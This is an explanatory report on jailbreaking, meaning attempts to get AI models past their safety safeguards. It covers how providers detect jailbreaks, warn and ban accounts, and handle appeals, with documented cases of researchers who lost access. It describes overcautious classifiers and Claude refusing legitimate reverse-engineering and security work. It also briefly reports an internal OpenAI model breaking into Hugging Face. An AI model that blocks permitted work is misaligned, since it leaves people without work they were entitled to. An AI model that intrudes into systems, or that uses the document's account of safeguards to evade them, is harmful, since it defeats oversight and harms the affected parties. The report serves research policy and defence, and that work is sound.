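# Account bans for AI jailbreak research, and how providers respond to reported bypasses

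## What is a jailbreak, and why can finding one break the rules?

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI model to give output that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help building weapons or writing malware, and add filters to catch what the training misses. Academics, security professionals and hobbyists test how well these safeguards hold. To show that a safeguard fails, a tester must usually get the model to produce the forbidden output, which the provider's rules prohibit. The provider can then treat the proof of the flaw as evidence of a violation and close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that several AI companies had suspended researchers during public-interest work.

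A tester can rarely avoid breaking the rules by stopping early. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for repairing individual jailbreaks, includes only cases in which the model gave usable harmful help. It leaves out vague or merely suggestive answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A provider's engineers presumably face the same difficulty when a report contains only a borderline answer. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

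### Kinds of jailbreak, and kinds of tester

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes jailbreaks that differ widely in what they unlock. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier but reaches only into this margin, where harm is very unlikely. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind that developers fear most, is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests.

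Universal jailbreaks are expensive to find against the best-defended models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It estimated that the most expensive model to jailbreak would cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest, and it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A high cost doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences.

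People who look for such flaws call their work red teaming, a term from computer security. Longpre and colleagues explain that a red team in that field is a group authorised to attack an organisation's systems as a real adversary would. AI researchers use the term more loosely, to include outsiders who test a released model with or without the company's consent, and testing without consent is what gets people into trouble.

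People who test systems without consent usually say they acted in good faith. The US Department of Justice defined good-faith security research in a 2022 policy for federal prosecutors. The policy does not bind a company deciding whether to keep a customer. Under its definition, a researcher accesses a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harming anyone, and uses the findings mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition beyond security to research into any behaviour that a usage policy normally disallows, and this wider definition is needed to cover jailbreak research. Both definitions depend on the researcher's purpose and care, but a provider reviewing an account sees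 mostly prompts, and a careful researcher's prompt can look the same as one from someone who wants to make a weapon.

### The rules a tester accepts

Two documents govern what a user may do. The usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses. The terms of service are a contract that requires the user to follow the usage policy, so breaching the policy also breaches the contract. The provider can then terminate the account or, in principle, sue.

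OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, require customers to comply with the company's usage policies and forbid them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI may suspend or terminate access for a breach of either document, or if it determines that someone's use could cause risk or harm to anyone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and real-money gambling. Later in the document, the rules on training other models allow customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". OpenAI does not explain where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins, so a researcher who wants to measure how often a model refuses has to guess whether the work is allowed.

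Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly incorporate its usage policy and separately forbid users to bypass its protective measures. The *Usage Policy*, which also covers business and developer customers, prohibits intentionally getting around the model's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and names jailbreaking as an example. The company may warn suspected violators or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This protects users whose innocent questions trigger a classifier, but does little for someone who repeatedly rewords a question to see what gets through.

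Both companies let testers send prompts that would otherwise break their rules, but only under a prior agreement. Neither company's clause on jailbreaking makes an exception for good intentions.

### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

Software companies have dealt with uninvited testers for decades, but AI companies don't simply copy their approach, partly for technical reasons. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a language model as operating on probabilistic rules learned from vast quantities of data, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that five, including Meta, gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for turning AI reports away.

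Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a matter of degree, which testers measure by the effort or money a jailbreak takes. UK AISI found that two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in the expert effort it needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Showing that a jailbreak works reliably takes many attempts, so more careful researchers build up more forbidden requests on their accounts.

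The same jailbreak can also work on services from companies that share no code. An ordinary bug usually affects only one company's code, although a flaw in a shared component can affect thousands of products. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one technique that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and another that worked on seven. The wording of each was almost identical across services. A researcher who reports such a jailbreak to one company and then publishes it may expose the customers of all the others.

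AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Programmers often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, according to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. A provider can block a particular jailbreak, but doing so usually has drawbacks. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Google has rejected jailbreak reports on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating the problem "may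 be completely infeasible", as quoted by Piao and colleagues.

Sinha and colleagues think that people exaggerate the difference between AI weaknesses and conventional security flaws. Conventional security has its own unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the industry copes by patching known exploits and making further attacks harder. They recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Piao and colleagues also describe a view that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. That argument is persuasive for leaks, but less so for a typical jailbreak, which exposes nobody's data and does harm only through what the user learns.

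How much a user gains from a jailbreak depends on what was already available. Anthropic gives the example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would rate zero on the company's draft severity scale. The issue became a practical dispute after Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic shut off the model for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that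 every other model it tested, including some far weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but comparison with weaker models is the right kind of check, since an attacker who can get the same code elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak.

### Why the account matters

Longpre and colleagues point out that a person needs an account to use the leading AI models and that nobody else sees what the models produce, whereas anyone can study a search engine without signing in and many social media posts are public. The company that makes an AI model therefore also decides who can examine it.

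Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, so researchers can run those models on their own computers without risking an account ban. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much safety research used Meta's Llama models. But results from an open model may not hold for a closed one, and researchers prefer to test systems that millions of people use, where a flaw poses an immediate risk.

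Losing an account can disrupt much more than one experiment, because researchers often use the same account for their other AI research. Longpre and colleagues report that the prospect of losing it makes researchers delay their testing or choose milder topics. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among people who went ahead with safety research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred. Anthropic, at least, also forbids banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's.

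### How security researchers report flaws

Coordinated disclosure is the practice that people hold up as a model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the maker. The two sides agree on a period of silence, usually 90 days, during which the maker repairs the flaw, and afterwards the researcher may publish. Users get a repaired product before attackers get the details, and the deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues describe an earlier history of legal threats and lawsuits against academics who found flaws, which led up to the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Over time, many companies published rules for outside testers, and some added bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope.

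The two jailbreaks of 2025 went through this process. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March and published its note on 25 April, fifty days later. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind Grok, only on 8 April, which left X seventeen days. According to the note, various vendors altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but of the seven companies in its vendor list only DeepSeek supplied a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to go on improving its protections. The procedure more or less worked, but there was no point at which the flaw could be declared fixed and the embargo was no longer needed, as there is with ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and wider coordination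 for flaws of this sort.

### Testing, publishing and keeping the account

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a person may test the safeguard, whether they may publish what they find, and whether the provider may close their account. Each needs a separate answer, and the answers can differ for the same person.

A company can promise not to sue a researcher and still ban their account. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask for two commitments: a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend or ban accounts for it. In a summary on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, several of the same researchers add that without the technical promise, honest testers avoid the flaws that malicious users exploit. A researcher who has permission to test may still not be free to publish,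 since they may have agreed to keep the details confidential until an embargo ends. Someone who experiments on an open model at home has no account to lose, but still has to decide whether to publish a technique that may work on other companies' products.

Breaking the terms of service is not by itself a crime. Under the Justice Department's policy, violating an access restriction in those terms is not enough on its own to warrant federal charges. The contract still lets OpenAI or Anthropic close the tester's account, though that doesn't settle whether closing it is sensible.

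## How do providers detect misuse and close accounts?

An account closure usually starts when the provider's software flags something the user typed or the model wrote. What happens next depends on the provider, how serious the content looks and what else the account has done. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a process that runs from automatic detection through warnings and suspensions to a ban, followed by a possible appeal, though neither promises every step in every case. Google, Meta and xAI enforce their own rules, and their procedures may differ at any step.

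### Detection during and after a conversation

The earliest check happens while the user is still talking to the model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's safety classifiers as versions of Claude instructed or further trained to spot one kind of violation each. Several can run on the same conversation at once. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images.

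OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it typically warns the user or blocks the model from answering, and that it bans people for "egregious behavior" only in very limited circumstances.

Providers also review conversations afterwards. A live classifier has to be fast and use little compute, because the user is waiting. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes more powerful classifiers that run later, without those limits, to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. A tester who gets past the live classifier may therefore still be caught. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train its models on conversations flagged for safety review even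 if the user has opted out of training, so a tester's prompts can improve the defences without the tester reporting them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for persistence. OpenAI says a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within one long conversation or across several. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

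A thorough jailbreak tester's account activity looks much like misuse. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked testers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. These testers had permission, but the account of someone testing without it would show the same repeated attempts.

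### From a flagged message to a flagged account

An account's record matters more than a single bad prompt. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and warns users that their account may be terminated. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may cut off one service or close the whole account.

Anthropic does something similar for customers of its API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends prompts to Claude. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's whole API account. Neither company states its thresholds in these documents, presumably because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. As a result, researchers can't work out how many tests are safe to run.

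Counting across an account is awkward for a laboratory whose members share one, because one person's jailbreak tests add to the same total as everyone else's work. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity while its members' own accounts remain in good standing. Members who log in see which organisation is on hold and can request a review.

### Does a person look before the ban?

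A jailbreak researcher can't count on a person reading the tests before OpenAI closes the account, because OpenAI's descriptions of human review vary in firmness. In April 2026 it wrote that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss "intent or nuance". *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, says only that OpenAI's team "may review flagged content". OpenAI's report on 2024 falls between the two, stating that the violations that can lead to termination "typically" result from manual review. The April statement is mainly about violence, which may explain its stronger wording.

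Anthropic's help page on appeals describes an investigation by its Safeguards team after a banned user appeals, but doesn't mention a human check before the ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, so software presumably makes most of these decisions.

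Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets some customers apply to change how it monitors them, which can mean that no human reviews their content. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection may be less accurate without that review. Microsoft notifies these customers when it detects possible abuse, and they should be ready to reply to avoid an interruption of service. This is useful for a university or security firm because it can explain a test while it still has access.

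### Warnings, suspensions and closures

OpenAI's help page on account restrictions, as it stood in mid-November 2026, is the company's most direct statement about jailbreaks and sanctions. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass "safety filters, content restrictions, or other safeguards" among the reasons for a warning. It lists "circumventing security controls" and continuing to break the rules after a warning among the reasons for permanent closure. OpenAI was less specific in an earlier help page, as of June, which gave "circumventing security or access restrictions" as a reason for deactivating an account and did not mention safety filters.

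The November wording suggests that someone who tries a jailbreak once should expect a warning and someone who keeps trying risks a ban. But OpenAI doesn't define "security controls", so a successful jailbreak could lead to either. OpenAI also doesn't promise a warning before it closes an account, because it gives users a chance to correct their behaviour only "for some policy violations". A temporary suspension, which falls between a warning and a ban, limits access for a period and has its own appeal link. OpenAI adds that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure, but this should reassure people who write about weapons or crime more than people who test safeguards.

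When OpenAI decides how severely to act, it considers factors such as legal requirements, the severity of the violation and earlier violations. Its list doesn't mention the user's purpose, though the list is not exhaustive. Considering severity puts jailbreak researchers at a disadvantage, because they need harmful output to prove a flaw. In the worst cases OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, so risky tests on a second account can endanger the main one.

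Anthropic gives three reasons for bans: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. People banned from its consumer plans can still log in to export their data or delete their account, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A banned researcher could therefore lose conversations they need to document a flaw.

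### What the contracts promise

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to people who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. They prohibit bypassing safeguards in almost the same words as OpenAI's terms for everyone else, but give users more protection when OpenAI closes an account. The information about Anthropic in the table below comes from its consumer terms that took effect in October 2025 and from *Account Suspension and Termination*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

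| | OpenAI, most countries | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic, consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorisation |
| Standard for closing an account | OpenAI determines that there was a breach or a risk of harm | The same, but "acting reasonably and objectively" | Anthropic may suspend or end access at any time |
| Notice before a ban | No promise | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | None required |
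| Reasons for a ban | OpenAI "may" give them | OpenAI "may" give them | None required |
| Refund | None unless the law requires it | No specific clause on bans | None after a violation |
| Appeal | Through customer support | Through customer support; local courts also available | Through a form on the website |

Under its terms for most countries, OpenAI promises advance notice before it closes a free account that has been inactive for over a year, but not before it bans a paying customer for a violation. In practice, users may get more than the contract guarantees, since the November help page tells them to look for the reason in the notice they received. European users should normally get enough notice to export their data, but OpenAI can skip the notice if it reasonably believes that continued access would harm the company or anyone else. It might well say that about somebody with a working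 jailbreak.

Business customers face similar rules. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids them to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. Anthropic's API terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let the company end a customer's access for any reason with 30 days' written notice. They also list separate grounds for termination, including exposing others to risk. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 also covers people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted for looser safeguards must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can withdraw their access if it sees violations, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

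### Appeals

A banned OpenAI user can appeal through a link in the notification email, or through a web form if they can't open the email. OpenAI asks for the account's identification numbers, any relevant information about its activity and an explanation of why the closure was a mistake. In its report on 2024, the company said that a human agent reviews these appeals. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for appeals in Britain, with more time for complex cases. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by filing manifestly unfounded notices.

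Users can see Anthropic's appeal form only when they are logged in with the banned account. Anthropic's help page has carried a notice that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email.

Some bans are errors, which an appeal should catch. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone replying to rvarella acknowledged that a "known issue" had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and asked affected users to open a support ticket. According to the thread's title, OpenAI had rejected an appeal without explanation.

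Both companies invite users to appeal if they think the company made a mistake. That process suits a novelist whose murder scene triggered a classifier much better than a jailbreak researcher, who usually did what the company accuses them of. The researcher has to ask for an exception to the rule, and neither company's appeal instructions mention good-faith research as a reason to grant one.

Most Americans who lose an appeal to OpenAI must go to individual arbitration or a small claims court, unless they opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. Europeans can use their local courts.

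### How many accounts do providers ban?

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for early 2025. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, quotes the company's figures for late 2025. The latest totals are from the page Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026.

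| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic published the numbers without an explanation. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or started to ban a different kind of account. A surge of automated sign-ups, for example, could account for millions of bans that don't reflect how the company treats individual customers.

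The rate of wrongful bans also can't be calculated from these totals. Users appealed about 3.5% of the account bans from early 2026. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned roughly 0.4% of the accounts. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably nearer the low estimate, since spammers have little reason to appeal when a new account is free, but some innocent users don't appeal either.

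For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Many of those decisions were about single posts, which a platform can restore at little risk, so Anthropic's lower reversal rate doesn't show that it makes fewer errors or is less willing to admit them.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The company files separate data on its sanctions in the EU. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in this data and may record several actions for one piece of content. The suspension count could therefore include many people who never lost access.

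None of the published totals shows how many researchers have lost accounts. Anthropic doesn't separate bans by reason or type of user, so a jailbreak tester counts the same as a spammer or someone who signed up from an unsupported country. One researcher with three accounts may count as three bans, while one who abandoned a project after a warning doesn't appear at all. Even a perfect breakdown of appeals would be misleading, because an upheld ban on a researcher who did jailbreak the model counts as a correct decision. Evidence about researchers has to come from individual cases.

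### Why an accurate system can still ban the wrong people

Accurate bans are difficult even with a very good detector, because attackers are rare. In this invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers and 200 to good-faith researchers. Its system flags 90% of both groups, because their prompts look alike, but only one in 10,000 of the other accounts. The provider bans every flagged account.

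The system then bans about 900 attackers, 180 researchers and 1,000 ordinary users. Attackers make up only 43% of the 2,080 bans. The system almost never flags an ordinary user by mistake, but there are nearly 10,000 ordinary users for every attacker, so mistaken bans outnumber correct ones. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. If the system flagged 0.1% of ordinary users instead, attackers would account for only 8% of bans.

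Now suppose an appeals process restores the accounts of 80% of wrongly banned users, including researchers, but also mistakenly restores those of 10% of the attackers. Then 90 attackers get their accounts back, while 810 attackers, 36 researchers and 200 ordinary users remain banned. The share of attackers among banned users rises to about 77%.

An 80% restoration rate is optimistic, because it requires nearly all the wrongly banned users to appeal. If only half of them appealed, and 80% of those succeeded, attackers would make up about 53% of the remaining bans. If the provider instead restored 80% of the wrongly banned ordinary users but rejected every researcher because they did break the rules, the attackers' share would be 68%, and all 180 researchers would stay banned. Even if the classifier never flagged another ordinary user, the provider would still ban 90% of the researchers, unless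 it had another way to identify them.

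## Which researchers have lost accounts, and why?

Few cases of researchers losing accounts are public, and most of the evidence comes from the researchers themselves. Some were testing safeguards, some had reported a flaw, and others were doing lawful work that resembled an attack. The provider often gave no detailed explanation, so it's easier to establish that a ban happened than why.

### People testing safeguards

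In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported suspensions of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot maker Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which suspended researchers most often. They found that OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy was "often lax", even though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost access, whether those people were testing jailbreaks, or whether they got their accounts back. Some of these suspensions may have been permanent bans, because the paper uses "suspension" loosely. Although the authors were campaigning for better protection for researchers, their statement is credible evidence that suspensions happened at all four companies, since many of them work in this field and would have heard about such cases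 directly. They found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at Anthropic, which has since introduced one.

OpenAI's warnings of September 2024 are better documented. The company had just released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason through a problem in steps before answering. It showed users only a filtered version of the reasoning, and some people tried to extract the rest, in some cases with jailbreaks. Futurism reported that OpenAI emailed users to say it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". OpenAI asked them to stop and warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" after further violations, according to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*. That was OpenAI's internal name for o1, so the threat applied to one model, not the whole account.

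Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received the email after a series of jailbreaks, and he had done what OpenAI accused him of. He complained that he was now "on the get banned list" although he was "researching for good", according to Lodhi in *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*.

Other users seem to have been warned for much less. One, who goes by thebes, said they got a warning whenever a prompt contained the words "reasoning trace". Another, Dyusha Gritsevskiy, reported getting the email for writing "internal reasoning". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, ran the most informative test. He told the model not to reveal anything about its reasoning trace and still received a warning in the chat. PC Gamer took this as strong evidence that OpenAI was reacting to certain phrases regardless of context. It was only one prompt, but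 apart from the phrase itself, it's hard to see what in it could have looked like an attack.

Several named people described similar messages, so OpenAI clearly sent these warnings. None reported losing access afterwards. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's chain of thought. Only the last is clearly about safety. Testers can therefore get into trouble for probing something that a company wants to keep from its competitors, even if the output would be harmless.

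In April 2025 OpenAI went further and banned Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publicly breaking new models soon after their release. It quickly reinstated him. The reasons for both decisions are poorly documented. Pliny openly bypassed safeguards, which OpenAI prohibits, so the company probably made an exception for him, perhaps because it valued his work or wanted to end the bad publicity.

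### People banned after reporting a flaw

Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*, lost four Midjourney accounts after he began publishing evidence that the newest version of its image generator would produce near copies of film stills. He discovered this in December 2023 and posted examples on X. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote at the time that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day. Marcus described Southen's work as red teaming because it showed that ordinary users could infringe copyright by accident.

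Southen opened a second account and reported more results, and Midjourney banned that too. He and Marcus then worked together and in two weeks found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games, including some their prompts hadn't named. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost both. Marcus and Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2024) that Midjourney kept his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues add that such losses quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

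Midjourney gave Southen no warning or justification. Just before Christmas, it apparently added a rule against using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, with penalties including "legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". In another clause, it warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

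Marcus and Southen conclude that Midjourney "apparently sought to suppress" their findings. The first two bans each followed a public report, the first within a day, which supports their conclusion. But Southen was also generating large numbers of images that may have infringed copyright, and Midjourney's terms already mentioned infringement when it first banned him. The company could have acted because of the images, the reports or both. The last two bans are weaker evidence of retaliation, because many companies close any new account that a banned user opens.

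The sources on this case are not independent of one another. Southen wrote the magazine article with Marcus and also co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues. Their account of the bans is specific and consistent, and there's little reason to doubt it, but their explanation of Midjourney's motive is an inference. Marcus and Southen also got near copies of famous characters from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing. They described filters there that seemed to change in response to reported problems, which is a much better way to deal with a flaw than banning the person who found it.

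### Has anyone been banned for a private jailbreak report?

No well-documented case shows a provider banning someone for privately reporting a jailbreak. Southen's case is the closest, but he reported his findings publicly, and they concerned copyright. Figueroa received a warning after his jailbreaks, but nothing suggests that a report to OpenAI prompted it.

There may be unpublished cases. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of theirs, and someone who reports a flaw confidentially may not be free to discuss what happened next. It would also be hard to prove that a report led to a ban. A researcher has to run the jailbreak before reporting it, so a ban a week after the report may be a delayed response to the tests. Convincing evidence would include the dates of the tests, the report and the ban, and ideally an internal message linking the ban to the report.

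The documented risk therefore comes from testing jailbreaks and publishing them. Researchers who keep quiet about a jailbreak can still be banned for testing it. Reporting it privately could help them by giving the provider an innocent explanation for the account's activity, but these cases offer no evidence either way.

### Reverse engineering in autumn 2026

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works, for example by translating a program's machine code back into something a person can read. Attackers use it to find weaknesses, and owners use it to repair a device or see what data it sends to the manufacturer. In October 2026 a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this much easier by connecting devices to coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People installed new operating systems on their smart TVs and revived gadgets their makers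 had abandoned.

*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 10 November, reported that Claude was refusing to take programs apart and that OpenAI had warned, restricted or banned some Codex users. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) dates the first reported ban to 12 October, when a Chinese-speaking user said that OpenAI had closed their four-year-old account after they tried the tool.

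The best-documented case is log4j, a security researcher on X who had been studying a 2025 Samsung television. The fullest account is a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Two days after log4j published his work, OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse", and he lost about $500 in credit. He insisted that he had only analysed his own devices locally and had never used OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities or write exploits.

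On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was coming. On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for "incorrectly deactivat[ing]" his account and restored his access after 11 days.

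There is good evidence that OpenAI made a mistake. The evidence for the email is log4j's screenshot, but it fits what Gogineni had already said in public. OpenAI's current policy is less clear. 凤凰网 reads the apology as official approval of any non-malicious reverse engineering, but by its own account the email mentioned neither reverse engineering nor a change of policy. Gogineni's post was an engineer's remark on social media, so a banned user could cite it in an appeal but couldn't rely on it. The fix also took time or was incomplete. On 2 November, a week after his post, another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning for a security review of their own code.

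As of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had closed or whether it would restore them all, according to VPNLab.io. That article doesn't mention log4j's reinstatement. It says ChatGPT users had also been complaining since early November about accounts deactivated without warning, so some people may have blamed reverse engineering for bans that had another cause.

Anthropic's users reported refusals but no bans over reverse engineering. When a classifier flags a request to one of the Fable models or Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back, according to the documentation described in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026). A researcher whose request is flagged by mistake therefore loses some time and gets a weaker answer, whereas log4j lost his OpenAI account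 over a similar mistake.

Koebler sees the crackdown as AI companies protecting hardware manufacturers from customers who want to escape their restrictions, but the stated reasons don't support that very well. OpenAI cited cyber abuse, not copyright, and restored log4j's account. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to study devices, said every reverse-engineering block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category. He thinks the companies are strict because they are under pressure not to help criminals. Koebler's theory better fits another Anthropic restriction. According to 凤凰网, the company has confirmed that it stops Claude Code from cloning games. Koebler also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a tool for taking games apart, had shut down, but its author said he closed it because other people in the field objected, not because of an AI company.

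Defenders run into the same filters. An internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards flagged the attack logs as an attack and blocked many of the requests, 凤凰网 reports. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker. Brown, who says the big companies' rules change without warning, is also buying hardware to run models himself. Neither had lost an account, but both found the commercial models too unreliable for legitimate security work.

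### Questions about biology and poisons

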